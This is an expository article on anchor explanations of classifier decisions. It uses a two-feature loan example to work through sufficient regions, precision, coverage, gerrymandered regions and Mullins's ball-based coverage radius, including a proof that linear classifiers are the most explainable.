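# Anchors: explaining a classifier's label by a simple region that contains the observation

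## Classifiers, label regions and sufficient conditions

An anchor explains a single output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It describes a simple region of possible inputs that contains the given input and in which the classifier always, or almost always, gives the same answer. For example, a bank that uses a classifier to sort loan applications might tell a successful applicant that the classifier approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and a debt of at most 20,000, and that the applicant meets both conditions.

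Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, introduced the term "anchor" for a rule that fixes a prediction, so that changes to the rest of the input rarely alter it. They developed the idea fully in *Anchors* (2018). Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, defined an explanation geometrically, as a "definably simple region" that contains the input and in which every point has that input's label.

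Such explanations are of interest partly for legal reasons. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as already establishing a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. They add that a developer cannot invent the explanation but must base it on the classifier and the case, and that ideally someone should be able to verify or contest it. The bank's statement can at least be contested, since one refusal of an applicant with an income of 50,000 and a debt of 10,000 would refute it.

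### A classifier as a division of feature space

Each input to a classifier is a list of values, its features, and the set of all possible lists is the feature space. With two numerical features the space is a plane, and distances and regions still make sense with two hundred, though nobody can picture the space. A classifier gives every point exactly one label, so the labels divide the space into parts that don't overlap, as Bishop explains in his textbook chapter on linear classification. The set of all points with a particular label is a label region (textbooks usually call it a decision region), and the surface between two label regions is a decision boundary. *Decision Boundaries*, a short introductory page from Princeton University, allows for label regions made of two or more pieces that do not touch.

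Mullins defines a classifier as a partition of space into label regions. On that definition, two programs that assign the same label to every point are the same classifier, even if they compute the labels differently, and an explanation by regions describes the partition rather than the computation. The partition always exists, but people may not be able to describe it. Mullins points out that the label regions of a decision tree (a classifier that applies a series of tests to the features) are made up of flat-sided pieces, while those of a neural network usually have no clear description.

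As an example, suppose a loan classifier uses two features, income and debt, both in units of 10,000. Among applicants, the two are independent and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. The feature space is therefore a square of side 10, and the share of applicants in any region is its area divided by 100. The classifier approves an application when income minus debt is at least 2 and refuses it otherwise.

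With income along the bottom of the square and debt up the side, the decision boundary is a straight line from income 2, debt 0 to income 10, debt 8. The approval region is the right-angled triangle below that line. Its two short sides have length 8, so its area is 8 × 8 / 2 = 32, and the classifier approves 32% of applicants. The observation, the input whose label needs explaining, is an applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 2. Income minus debt is 5, and the classifier approves the application.

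### Explaining one label

The formula "income minus debt is at least 2" describes this classifier completely, but most classifiers in use have no formula that a person could understand. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses decision trees to show how a single label can still be explained when the whole classifier is too large to understand. A person can understand all of a small tree, so the tree itself is a global explanation of every label it gives. In a large tree that is not too deep, the answers along the path to a label are a manageable explanation of that label. This explanation is local because it explains why one observation got its label without describing the rest of the classifier. For a classifier without readable paths, a separate method has to produce the local explanation afterwards, and such explanations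 are called post hoc.

Local explanations can take quite different forms, even for the loan applicant. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that receives the other label. For example, the classifier would have refused the application if the income had been the same but the debt a little over 5. An explanation by feature weights shows how much each feature affects the result, and here one unit of debt cancels one unit of income. An anchor would state that every application with an income of at least 4 and a debt of at most 2 is approved.

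Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors to address a problem with their earlier method, LIME, which fits a weighted sum of the features to the classifier's behaviour near the observation. They objected that a reader cannot tell how far from the observation the weights hold, and may apply them to inputs for which they are wrong. In the loan example the weights hold everywhere because the boundary is a straight line, but with a crooked boundary they would change from place to place. An anchor's conditions determine which inputs it covers, so a reader can check whether it applies to a given input.

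### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result holds whenever the condition does. It is necessary if the result never holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses elephants as an example. If elephants have trunks, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. On the standard account, A is sufficient for B exactly when B is necessary for A.

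On a map of label regions, a condition is sufficient for approval if every point that meets it lies in the approval region. It is necessary if every point in the approval region meets it.

An income of at least 2 is necessary for approval by the loan classifier, because debt cannot fall below 0. It is not sufficient, since 80% of applicants have such an income and the classifier approves only 40% of them. An income of at least 4 together with a debt of at most 2 is sufficient, because the difference between them is then at least the required 2. This condition is not necessary, since the classifier also approves an applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 5. Five-eighths of all approved applicants fall outside the condition. The classifier's own formula is both necessary and sufficient, so it describes the approval region exactly.

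A sufficient region is a set of points that contains the observation and in which every point has the observation's label. Points outside the region may have the same label or a different one. This is easy to forget, because in conversation "if your debt is at most 2" tends to suggest "and otherwise not". Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". A review with both words almost certainly gets the label "positive". If either word is missing, the reader cannot tell from the anchor which label the program will give.

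Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". An anchor gives only a sufficient condition. On the standard account, a sufficient condition mainly lets us infer the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats whether the condition is also the reason why the observation has that label as a separate question.

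### Rules and regions

In this literature, a rule is a conjunction of conditions, all of which an input must meet. Each condition, or predicate, usually concerns a single feature. For a numerical feature, it is typically a threshold, such as "debt at most 2". For a feature like marital status, or the presence of a word, it specifies a value. *MAnchors* (2025), a paper on speeding up the search for anchors, defines predicates only in this second way.

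A rule's region is the set of points that meet all its conditions. When the conditions are thresholds on numerical features, the region is a box, which restricts each feature to an interval that may lack an upper limit, a lower limit or both. The region for "Income at least 4 and debt at most 2" is a rectangle in the corner of the square where incomes are high and debts low. The region for "Debt at most 2" is also a box, a strip along the whole bottom edge, because the rule doesn't limit income.

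Boxes from real classifiers look much the same. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier made of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would end in late payment or default. One of their anchors for a bad loan has a single condition, a FICO score (an American credit rating) of at most 649. An anchor for a good loan has two conditions, a FICO score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. All the other features can take any value.

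One can also turn a box back into a rule by reading the rule off its sides. A rule and its region therefore describe the same thing, and Dasgupta and colleagues build their account on this. They group anchors with decision trees and highlighted text as "explicitly scoped rules". Each such explanation describes a region that contains the observation, in a form that makes it easy to check whether any other point lies there too. The region need not have a geometric shape. In another of their examples, a classifier labels a photograph of a landscape "savannah", and the explanation is that the picture contains a zebra. The region is the set of all pictures that contain a zebra, and a person can check whether a picture belongs to it by looking.

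Rules of different lengths can describe the same region, so length is a property of the rule, while size is a property of the region. For example, "debt at most 2" and "debt at most 2 and debt at most 5" describe the same strip, though the second rule is twice as long. Some regions can't be described by a rule made of single-feature thresholds. The triangular approval region is one of these, because its slanting side depends on income and debt together.

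A ball, the set of all points closer to a given centre than a given distance (the radius), has none either. In the plane it is a disc. The ball of radius 1 around the loan applicant contains everyone whose point in the square lies less than one unit from income 7 and debt 2. It is a sufficient region because income minus debt stays above 3.5 everywhere in it. Mullins uses balls as anchors where Ribeiro and colleagues use boxes. Dasgupta and colleagues also allow balls, for explanations that give a typical example and cover whatever lies close enough to it.

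### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe how a region relates to a classifier and to the inputs it meets. In the definitions of Günther and colleagues, the coverage of a rule is the probability that a randomly drawn input satisfies it, and its precision is the probability that an input which satisfies it has the observation's label. With P for the distribution of inputs and R for the region:

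coverage(R) = P(R)

precision(R) = P(points of R with the observation's label) / P(R)

A perfect anchor has a precision of exactly 1. Mullins uses "coverage" in a different sense, for a length that he derives from the radii of balls. "Coverage radius" is a safer name for that length.

The rule "debt at most 2", which the applicant only just meets, is one possible explanation of the approval. It covers a strip 10 wide and 2 high, so its area is 20 and its coverage is 20%. The classifier refuses incomes below 2 at a debt of 0 and incomes below 4 at a debt of 2. The refused part of the strip is therefore 3 wide on average and 2 high, with an area of 6. The remaining area of 14 is approved, so the precision is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The empty rule, which has no conditions and applies to everyone, has a coverage of 100% and a precision of 32%, the overall approval rate. Applicants with low debt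 are therefore more than twice as likely to be approved as applicants overall, but 30% of them are still refused.

Adding the condition "income at least 4" removes all the refusals from the region, which raises precision to 100% and lowers coverage to 12%. An extra condition never raises coverage, because it can only remove points from a region, but it can raise or lower precision. For example, the applicant also meets the condition "income at most 7". Adding that to "debt at most 2" instead gives a box with an area of 14 that still contains all 6 units of refusals, so its precision is 8/14, or about 57%, which is lower than the precision of "debt at most 2" alone.

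A precision of 1 is also slightly weaker than sufficiency. If the loan classifier required a difference strictly greater than 2, it would reject the applicant at the corner of the box, with income 4 and debt 2. A single point has probability zero, so the precision would still be 1, but the box would no longer be a sufficient region.

Exceptions of that size hardly matter in practice. The choice of distribution matters more, because both numbers depend on it. Strict sufficiency doesn't depend on the distribution, since it requires the same label at every point of the region, however unlikely. If nobody with an income below 4 ever applied to the bank, "debt at most 2" would have a precision of 100%, even with the same classifier and the same strip.

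## Why an unrestricted sufficient region explains nothing

A region is sufficient for approval only if it contains no refused applicants. Even under this strict standard, every observation has a sufficient region under every classifier, and usually an enormous number of them. The claim that an observation lies in some region with a uniform label is therefore true whatever the classifier does, so it explains nothing. If an anchor explains a label, it does so because of some further restriction on the region.

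### Regions that always qualify

Let x be the observation and L its label region. A set is a sufficient region exactly when it contains x and lies inside L. The smallest such set is {x} and the largest is L itself. Adding any other members of L to {x} also gives a sufficient region.

None of this depends on how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier assigned each possible application a label by a single coin toss and always returned that label. Its decisions would have no rationale, yet each would have a sufficient region. Such regions are also numerous. If a bank had only 100 possible applicants and approved 32 of them, one could group an approved applicant with any selection of the other 31 approved applicants, which gives 2³¹ sufficient regions, or a little over two billion.

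Mullins raises this difficulty immediately after defining an anchor. He accepts that an anchor is a sufficient condition for the label but calls this alone "unhelpful", since "an anchor could be an arbitrary subset of a label" (meaning a label region). He therefore requires the region to be definably simple. Some simple condition must relate the points of the anchor to one another, and that condition serves as the reason for the label. For the loan applicant with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, the reason might be that the income is at least 4 and the debt at most 2.

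### Empty, circular and gerrymandered regions

"Unhelpful" covers several different faults, and a restriction that removes one of them may leave another in place.

The observation alone is an empty explanation, because calling {x} a sufficient region for approval only means that the classifier approves x. If a bank tells this applicant "we approve applicants with an income of exactly 7 and a debt of exactly 2", the applicant learns only that the bank approved the application. Günther and colleagues call an explanation that repeats the prediction tautological, and point out that it is still perfectly faithful to the classifier. In the loan example, the single point has coverage 0, and its precision is undefined because the formula for precision divides by coverage.

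Standards of correctness do little to rule out empty explanations. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) proposes ten axioms for methods that explain a label by listing some of the observation's feature values. A method that always listed all the values would satisfy six. It would always give an explanation, no input would contradict that explanation, and explanations of different labels would never conflict. The four axioms it would fail forbid including superfluous values or leaving out other valid explanations.

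Dasgupta and colleagues illustrated this emptiness by comparing four ways of highlighting words to explain how a classifier labels film reviews. One method highlighted every word, which is perfectly sufficient by definition. But estimating sufficiency from data requires finding other reviews to which the same explanation applies and looking at their labels. In samples of 1,000 reviews, highlighting every word gave each review its own explanation, leaving no other reviews to check it against. The estimate was therefore 0, which doesn't mean the explanations were wrong. Anchors scored 0.61, and even highlighting the first word of every review scored 0.48.

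The complete input can also fail as an explanation if explanations take a different form. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that the complete input always succeeds when all inputs have the same size, as the rows of a table do. Texts and graphs vary in size, and their explanations are often parts of the input that apply to everything containing them. The one-word review "great" is part of the review "not great", so the presence of "great" doesn't guarantee a positive label, even though it is the whole of the shorter review. Weinbauer and colleagues found such clashes in nine of the ten datasets they examined. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule with the other label.

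This does not refute the triviality argument, because {x} is still a sufficient region. An explanation by parts cannot describe {x}, so it avoids that trivial answer but leaves some observations with no sufficient explanation. Weinbauer and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, which requires only that the label stay the same when everything outside the explanation is deleted. Every input has an explanation that meets this standard, because the explanation can be the whole input. They identify tasks in which such explanations provide no information about the classifier.

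The whole label region has a different fault, which lies in how it is described. Calling it "the points labelled like this one" gives a circular explanation: the classifier approved this application because it is one of those that the classifier approves. Describing the same triangle as "income minus debt is at least 2" avoids the circularity. Coverage and precision don't show the fault. The region covers 32% of applicants with a precision of 100%, whereas the box "income at least 4 and debt at most 2" covers only 12% with the same precision.

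Dasgupta and colleagues rule out such descriptions in their framework by requiring that whether an explanation applies to an input depend "solely on the instance and not on the true or predicted label". Otherwise, an explanation could use the word "approved", and one would have to run the classifier to find out whether it applies to a new applicant. By then, one would no longer need the explanation to predict the result.

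An arbitrary subset of the label region need not be empty, but it is gerrymandered. Suppose we take the loan applicant and add every approved applicant whose income, in units of 10,000, has 7 as its third decimal, such as an income of 71,470 (7.147 in those units). About a tenth of incomes have that digit, so the region covers about 3.2% of applicants, and the classifier approves everyone in it. But refused applicants have a 7 in that place about as often as approved ones do, and changing it to a 6 would hardly ever affect the decision. The only thing in this description that could account for the members' approval is that the classifier approved them.

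Listing the members would avoid the word "approved", but the list would be endless. The digit could also be added to a sensible rule. "Income at least 4, debt at most 2, and 0 as the third decimal of income" is true of our applicant, guarantees approval and doesn't mention the label. It covers about 1.2% of applicants, a tenth of what the rule covers without the digit. The digit still plays no part in guaranteeing approval, which is an instance of what philosophers of science call the problem of irrelevant conditions.

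### Why larger regions are not enough

The smallest sufficient region gives an empty explanation, and choosing the largest instead also fails if size is the only restriction. Ribeiro and colleagues and Mullins both prefer larger anchors because larger ones describe more of the classifier's behaviour. But without another restriction, a search for the greatest coverage always returns the label region, because it is sufficient and contains every other sufficient region.

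It would return the whole approval triangle for the loan applicant, and the same triangle for an applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 5 and for everyone else the classifier approves. All refused applicants would likewise share one region, the remaining 68% of the square. An explanation chosen this way depends on the observation only through its label, which the applicant already knows.

Allowing a few exceptions makes the problem worse. If a precision of 95% is enough, the search can take the whole approval triangle, with its area of 32, and add refused applicants until they make up 5% of the region. The total area is then 32/0.95, or about 33.7. Any choice of refused applicants for the extra 1.7 gives the same coverage and precision, so the winning region would be the label region plus an arbitrary set of mistakes.

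Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, make a similar point about a broader class of explanations. They treat a local explanation as a region around the observation and a simple classifier meant to imitate the original one inside that region. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the two classifiers disagree. An anchor can be treated as an explanation of this kind whose simple classifier gives every point the observation's label, so its local loss is 1 minus its precision.

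A region that contains only the observation has a loss of 0, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such an explanation "obviously worthless" because it gives no insight beyond the label. If the region covers the whole feature space, the simple classifier has to approximate the original everywhere, and one could then use it in place of the original. They conclude that the ideal size is unclear, and they treat size as a property of an explanation rather than a measure of its validity.

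The upper extreme in their remark is the whole square, which is larger than the label region. The constant answer "approve" would be wrong for 68% of the applicants in the square, so the label region is the most an anchor can cover without error. An explanation that can use a sloping line instead of a constant answer can cover the whole square with no loss, but only by restating the loan classifier's formula.

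Size becomes a sensible criterion once we fix the form of the region. Ribeiro and colleagues maximise coverage only among rules whose conditions all hold for the observation and whose precision reaches a required level. We can do the same for the loan applicant, using boxes and allowing no exceptions. If the rule limits debt to at most b, it must require an income of at least b + 2. The box is then 8 − b wide and b high, and its area b(8 − b) is greatest when b is 4. The largest sufficient box is therefore "income at least 6 and debt at most 4", which covers 16% of applicants, half of all those approved.

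This answer does depend on the observation. An applicant with an income of 9 and a debt of 6 falls outside that box because the debt is too high. The largest sufficient box for this second applicant is "income at least 8 and debt at most 6", with a coverage of 12%.

Even with the form fixed, "as large as possible" can mean more than one thing. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from a set of features whose values guarantee the label and widens the permitted values of each until adding any other value would break the guarantee. By this standard, the box "income at least 4 and debt at most 2" is already as large as possible, although it covers 12% rather than 16%, because lowering the income limit or raising the debt limit would let in a refused applicant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) also favours greater coverage, and counts one explanation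 as covering more than another when it covers every input the other does. It too compares only explanations of a fixed form, which hold some features at the observation's values and leave the others free. In all these cases, the search can reach the whole label region only if that region has the permitted form.

### The label region written out in full

Counting the label region among the failures may seem wrong. If there are only two labels, a full description of the region determines the classifier completely, because every point outside it must have the other label. With three labels, the description would not determine how the classifier divides the remaining points between the other two. For the loan classifier, the description is a single inequality, which is about as good an explanation as an applicant could ask for.

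This objection is correct within its scope, and it limits the triviality argument to showing that the mere existence of a sufficient region is uninformative. A particular region may still be very informative if we can apply its description without knowing the labels.

For a complicated classifier, however, the description is likely to be about as complicated as the classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues trained decision trees with between 64 and 2,048 leaves on the Adult dataset, which records people's age, education, work and income. Each leaf covers a box, so describing a label region of the largest tree could mean listing hundreds of boxes. A given person falls into exactly one of them. The rest would describe the classifier accurately but wouldn't help explain that person's label.

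Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it makes the set of possible classifiers less complex, and by that test the long list is highly informative. They prove that a perfect anchor with positive coverage is informative even if the classifier may be a decision tree of any depth, because the anchor rules out every tree that gives the opposite label within the region. This argument doesn't depend on the region being a box, so it would also apply to the gerrymandered region with the 7s, if somebody could specify its members without using the label. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle what the information consists of or how a person could extract it. It is reasonable to require an anchor to be informative, but that requirement cannot distinguish a usable region from an unusable one.

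### Simplicity, size and the label

Each obvious restriction removes only some of the faults. Requiring a minimum size rules out the single point but not the circular description. Requiring a description that doesn't mention the label rules out the circular description but allows the single point, since "income 7 and debt 2" doesn't mention approval. It also allows the rule with the idle digit.

Requiring a simple description helps more, provided that we first settle which terms it may use. If the label is a permitted term, the circular description is the simplest, because no rule about income and debt is shorter than the word "approved". The usual definitions of an anchor avoid this circularity because they use thresholds on features or distances from a centre, neither of which refers to the label. These terms also make the digit condition hard to express. Picking out the incomes between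 0 and 10 whose third decimal is 7 would take a thousand separate intervals, and a box allows only one interval per feature.

A simple description does not guarantee a large region. Mullins observes that any observation with an anchor has many anchors, because every anchor contains smaller balls around the observation, and all of them are equally simple from a topological point of view. The ball of radius 0.001 around the loan applicant is no harder to describe than the ball of radius 1, but it covers only about three applicants in a hundred million. Mullins therefore adds a preference for the greatest coverage as a separate step. Ribeiro and colleagues are right that short rules are likely to have high coverage, but a short rule such as "income between 6.999 and 7.001" can cover very few applicants.

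Preferring larger regions is therefore useful, as long as the regions are limited to those a vocabulary can describe. It rules out the tiny ball, as well as conditions that don't improve precision. For example, adding "income at most 9" to the rule "income at least 4 and debt at most 2" excludes some approved applicants without increasing precision, so the shorter rule is preferred for its greater coverage.

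Even this combination sometimes leads back to the single point. Amgoud and colleagues give an example with two features, each of which is either 0 or 1. The classifier gives the label 0 when the features are equal and the label 1 when they differ. If the observation has 0 for both, fixing only one feature still allows an input with the other label. A rule of this form must therefore fix both features to guarantee the label, and it then covers only the observation. Yet the region with label 0 has a simple description, "the two features are equal". A vocabulary that included this description would yield a region twice as large, and arguably a much better explanation.

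## A ball inside the label region

Mullins defines an anchor as an open ball that contains the observation and lies entirely inside the observation's label region. A ball contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, so it can't consist of approved applicants from scattered places, as a gerrymandered region does.

The observation need not be at the centre of the ball. A centred ball can't extend further in any direction than the distance to the nearest point with another label, even if there is more room on the other side. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) describes a search for the largest cube, centred on the observation, in which an explanation stays accurate. For the loan applicant, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2, the largest centred square without a refusal runs from income 5.5 to 8.5 and from debt 0.5 to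 3.5. It covers 9% of applicants, while the largest sufficient box, an off-centre square, covers 16%.

The difference can be much greater in practice. In an experiment in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024), regions that grew outwards from the observation captured about 10% of the surrounding cluster of points with two features and 0.5% with ten. They stopped early because they met a place where the explanation failed. The paper's own method, which looks for a large box containing the observation, captured about 80% and 48%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also allow off-centre balls in one of their proofs about linear explanations.

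### Why a ball counts as simple

A set is open if every point in it has some ball around it that lies in the set. An open set therefore contains none of its boundary points. Open balls are basic open sets, which means that every open set is a union of them. For instance, the approval triangle without its edges is a union of infinitely many discs.

The Borel hierarchy ranks sets by how many stages it takes to build them from open sets. The operations are taking a complement (everything outside a set) and joining or intersecting sets that can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Open sets are at the bottom, with a Borel rank of 1. The set of rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) takes a second stage because it is made by joining single points, each of which is the complement of an open set.

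Mullins calls balls definably simple because they are basic open sets, and treats sets of higher rank as more complex. His less technical reason, that the points in a ball are close to one another, is probably more persuasive. The bank would be telling the applicant that the classifier approves everyone similar enough to a certain typical case, including the applicant.

### A larger radius as a stronger reason

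The coverage radius of an observation is the supremum of the radii of its anchors, which is the smallest number that none of those radii exceeds. It is zero if the observation has no anchor and infinite if its anchors can be arbitrarily large.

An anchor for one observation is an anchor for every other point inside it, so the same reason covers more cases when the ball is larger. Mullins concludes that the coverage radius measures how strong a reason is.

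He illustrates this with a decision tree that has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental details of its training data. Two observations have the same label, but one lies in a small region that the tree created by mistake and the other in a much larger one. The first has a smaller coverage radius and so a weaker explanation. Suppose a bank's tree refused everyone with an income near 3 and a debt near 6, except in a square of side 0.2 around one past applicant who happened to repay. An applicant in that square would have a coverage radius of at most 0.1, and the best disc would cover about 0.03% of applicants.

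A small radius would be a useful warning here, but it would not prove that the tree was wrong, because a narrow exception can be correct. A broad rule can also be mistaken. Mullins accepts this and notes that how explainable a classifier is may be unrelated to whether it has learned correctly.

### The most explainable classifier

Mullins compares whole classifiers by their lowest and highest coverage radius over all points. The best possible result is an infinite radius at every point. He proves that a classifier with more than one label achieves this exactly when it is linear, has two labels, and has its boundary removed.

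A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, which divides the space into two half-spaces. The boundary has to be left unlabelled because its points have no anchors. For example, the loan classifier approves an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 4, who is exactly on the line, but any disc that contains this applicant also contains refused ones. Mullins therefore allows a classifier to leave a negligible set of points unlabelled. Such a set has probability zero under any density and is "meagre", a topological notion of smallness, so it can't contain a ball.

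Every remaining point has an infinite coverage radius. For example, suppose income and debt can take any value, including negative ones. The loan applicant is then 3/√2, or about 2.12, from the boundary. If we place the centre of a disc at a distance t from the applicant, directly away from the boundary, and give the disc a radius of t + 1, it contains the applicant and stops about 1.12 short of the boundary. This holds for every positive t, so the radius has no limit.

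The converse takes more work. Suppose that every point has an infinite coverage radius, and take a sequence of ever larger anchors for one point x. The first step, which Mullins proved with Paul Larson, is that these balls together fill at least a half-space with x on its edge. Put x at the origin, let q be the centre of one of the balls and p any other point, and let θ be the angle between the directions from x to p and from x to q. By the law of cosines,

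|p − q|² = |p|² + |q|² − 2|p||q| cos θ

so p is closer to q than x is whenever

|p| < 2|q| cos θ

The ball contains x, so when the inequality holds it also contains p. If the centres stay within a limited distance of x, the growing balls fill the whole space. Otherwise, we can choose balls whose centres move ever farther from x, in directions that approach a limit. For any p on the side of x that the limiting direction points towards, cos θ approaches a positive number while |q| grows without limit, so the inequality eventually holds and one of the balls contains p.

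All these balls lie in the label region of x, so every label region contains a half-space. Two half-spaces with no points in common must have parallel boundaries and face away from each other. A third half-space would overlap at least one of them, so the classifier can have at most two labels.

The last step is to show that each label region is itself a half-space. Every point in the region has its own half-space, and all of these are parallel and face the same way. They are therefore nested, so their union is also a half-space. Any gap between the two label regions would be a slab of unlabelled points. The unlabelled points form a negligible set, which can't contain a ball, so the slab has no thickness and the two regions meet at a single flat boundary.

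Mullins calls the result unsurprising. It is interesting because it uses only the map of labels, not weights or formulas, to reach the common opinion that linear classifiers are easy to explain. He adds that a curved boundary always limits the size of the anchors for some points on one side. For example, if a classifier approved only the applicants inside a circle of radius 3, no approved applicant could have an anchor with a radius above 3.

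The measure is less useful for ranking other classifiers, a limitation he does not discuss. In the unbounded plane, a single square corner in the boundary makes the lowest coverage radius zero, because the discs that fit into the corner shrink as the observation approaches its tip. The highest is usually infinite, because discs of any size fit in the outermost regions of a decision tree. A tree with one corner can therefore get the same two scores as a tree with a thousand.

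### A classifier without anchors

At the opposite extreme, Mullins describes a classifier with one numerical feature that gives one label to rational numbers and another to irrational numbers. Every interval contains both kinds, so no observation has an anchor and the coverage radius is zero everywhere. He says such a classifier is unlikely to come up in practice.

The case is still awkward for his measure, because the classifier counts as the least explainable of all even though always answering "irrational" would predict its labels almost perfectly. The rational numbers have probability zero under any density, so a randomly drawn input almost certainly gets the label "irrational", and any interval has a precision of 1 for that label.

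Mullins acknowledges that removing a boundary can raise the coverage radius, but that removing other negligible sets can eliminate it. For example, removing every point with all-rational coordinates from any classifier leaves no ball intact, so no observation has an anchor, even though the classifier has changed only on a set of probability zero.

### The largest disc for the loan applicant

The infinite radius of the loan applicant depends on people who can't exist. As the disc grows, its centre moves towards higher incomes and lower debts, and the debts soon become negative. If the disc must stay inside the square of possible applicants, the largest one is the circle that touches all three sides of the approval triangle. Its radius is half of what remains when the long side is subtracted from the sum of the short ones:

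r = (8 + 8 − 8√2) / 2 = 8 − 4√2 ≈ 2.34

The disc's centre is at an income of about 7.66 and a debt of about 2.34, so the disc touches the bottom and right-hand edges of the square. The applicant is only 0.74 from the centre. The disc has an area of about 17.2, so its coverage is about 17%, slightly more than the 16% of the largest sufficient box. The largest disc centred on the applicant would have a radius of 2 and a coverage of 12.6%.

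An applicant with an income of 9.9 and a debt of 0.1 is close to the best possible candidate, but is also close to a corner of the square. Because the disc must stay inside the square, the largest one that contains this applicant has a radius of only 0.34. Oddly, by Mullins's measure, the bank would have a much weaker reason to approve this application than the first one.

One could instead let discs extend past the edges of the square and count only the possible applicants inside them. Both applicants would again have an infinite radius, but there would be no largest disc. Ever larger discs would come arbitrarily close to covering the whole approval triangle, so preferring larger discs would lead back to the label region.

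### Units and the number of features

Mullins concedes that the coverage radius depends on the scale of the features. Stretching a single axis turns balls into ellipsoids and turns other regions into balls.

Suppose the bank starts to record debt in thousands and keeps income in tens of thousands. It still approves the same people. The largest disc that contains our applicant and only approved people now has a radius of about 3.15. This disc includes only debts between about 13,700 and 20,000, and its coverage has fallen from 17% to 3.1%, but its larger radius makes the reason for approval appear stronger. The bank could avoid arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its spread among applicants, but the radius would then depend on who applied.

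The theorem itself still holds if the units change, because stretching an axis leaves a flat boundary flat, but it doesn't hold under every change of scale. For example, if the bank recorded the logarithm of income instead, the loan classifier's boundary would be curved, and the classifier would no longer be among the most explainable.

A ball also restricts every feature. The explanation for the loan applicant would be that the classifier approves everyone for whom

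(income − 7.66)² + (debt − 2.34)² < 5.49

This is harder to read than two thresholds and gets longer with every feature. A ball also has to include features that the classifier ignores, which a rule can leave out. If the bank also recorded a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 that didn't affect its decisions, a ball inside the feature space could have a radius of at most 0.5.

With many features, balls also cover little of the space. The largest disc in a square fills 79% of it, but the largest ball in a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25%. If the label region were such a cube, the best ball would miss nearly all of it, although a rule could describe it exactly.

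### Generality and safety

An applicant can have a large coverage radius even when a small change would alter the label. Consider an applicant with an income of 6 and a debt of 3.99. The classifier would refuse this person if the debt were just over 100 higher. In the unbounded plane, the applicant still has an infinite coverage radius, as everyone off the boundary does. In the square, the largest disc containing this applicant is the same as the first applicant's, so the radius is also 2.34.

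*Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) measures safety with a different length, the geometric margin, which is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Any counterfactual within a given distance of the input must lie in the shell between two balls centred on the input, one with the margin as its radius and the other with that distance as its radius. The first applicant's margin is 2.12 and the second's is about 0.007.

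*The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) describes explanations by rules as resistant to perturbation, meaning that they apply to a neighbourhood of the observation. The second applicant's explanation does, but the neighbourhood is tiny. Neither of Mullins's papers discusses the contrast with the margin. This contrast is more a limit on what the coverage radius means than an objection to it, since a reason can apply to many people and still only just apply to this applicant.

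### The choice of shape

Borel rank does little to justify restricting the regions to balls, because regions that this restriction excludes can also have rank 1. For example, the approval region without its boundary is open, so it has rank 1, and so does a gerrymandered collection of open strips. Calling balls "basic" isn't enough to justify the choice either, because topology allows many collections of basic open sets, including the collection of all open sets.

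In the 2023 paper, Mullins allows not only balls but any shape that meets two conditions. Every point must lie in some region of that shape, and where two such regions overlap, every point in the overlap must lie in a region of the same shape contained in the overlap. Balls and boxes qualify. So does "any open set", which would again allow the whole label region, minus its boundary, as an explanation. Mullins accepts that some permitted shapes would make poor explanations.

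This more general approach helps establish when explanations exist. A classifier is explainable, in the 2023 sense, if every point has an anchor, apart from a negligible set of edge cases. Mullins shows that the same classifiers are explainable whether anchors are balls or boxes, because every ball around a point contains a box around it and the reverse. He also proves that a majority vote among explainable classifiers is explainable, and he conjectures that the classifiers people actually use are explainable too. He concedes that the existence of an anchor guarantees nothing about its size.

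The shape of a ball greatly affects how large a region it can cover. *Structure of Nested Sequences of Balls in Banach Spaces* (Bandyopadhyay, Fonf and colleagues, 2003) studies what a sequence of growing balls can fill under different definitions of distance. With ordinary distance, the balls fill a half-space or the whole space. With other distances, they may fill only the intersection of several half-spaces. For example, if the distance between two applicants is the larger of their differences in income and debt, the "balls" are squares. Squares that grow without limit from a fixed top left corner at income 4 and debt 2 fill the region "income at least 4 and debt at most 2".

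Mullins's theorem would therefore fail if squares replaced round balls. A classifier that divided the plane into four quadrants, each with its own label, wouldn't be linear, but it would have an infinite radius at every point off the boundaries. The claim that linear classifiers are uniquely the most explainable depends on using round balls, and neither of Mullins's papers gives a reason for that choice that would exclude squares.

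The 2023 paper also replaces the radius with a measure of volume or probability. Mullins points out that volume can't distinguish between unbounded regions, since they may all have infinite volume even if one contains another. When the input distribution is unknown, he recommends using only bounded regions. A rule must then mention every unbounded feature, which sets a minimum length for explanations. He acknowledges that people may prefer explanations with fewer features and that his framework may not capture this preference.

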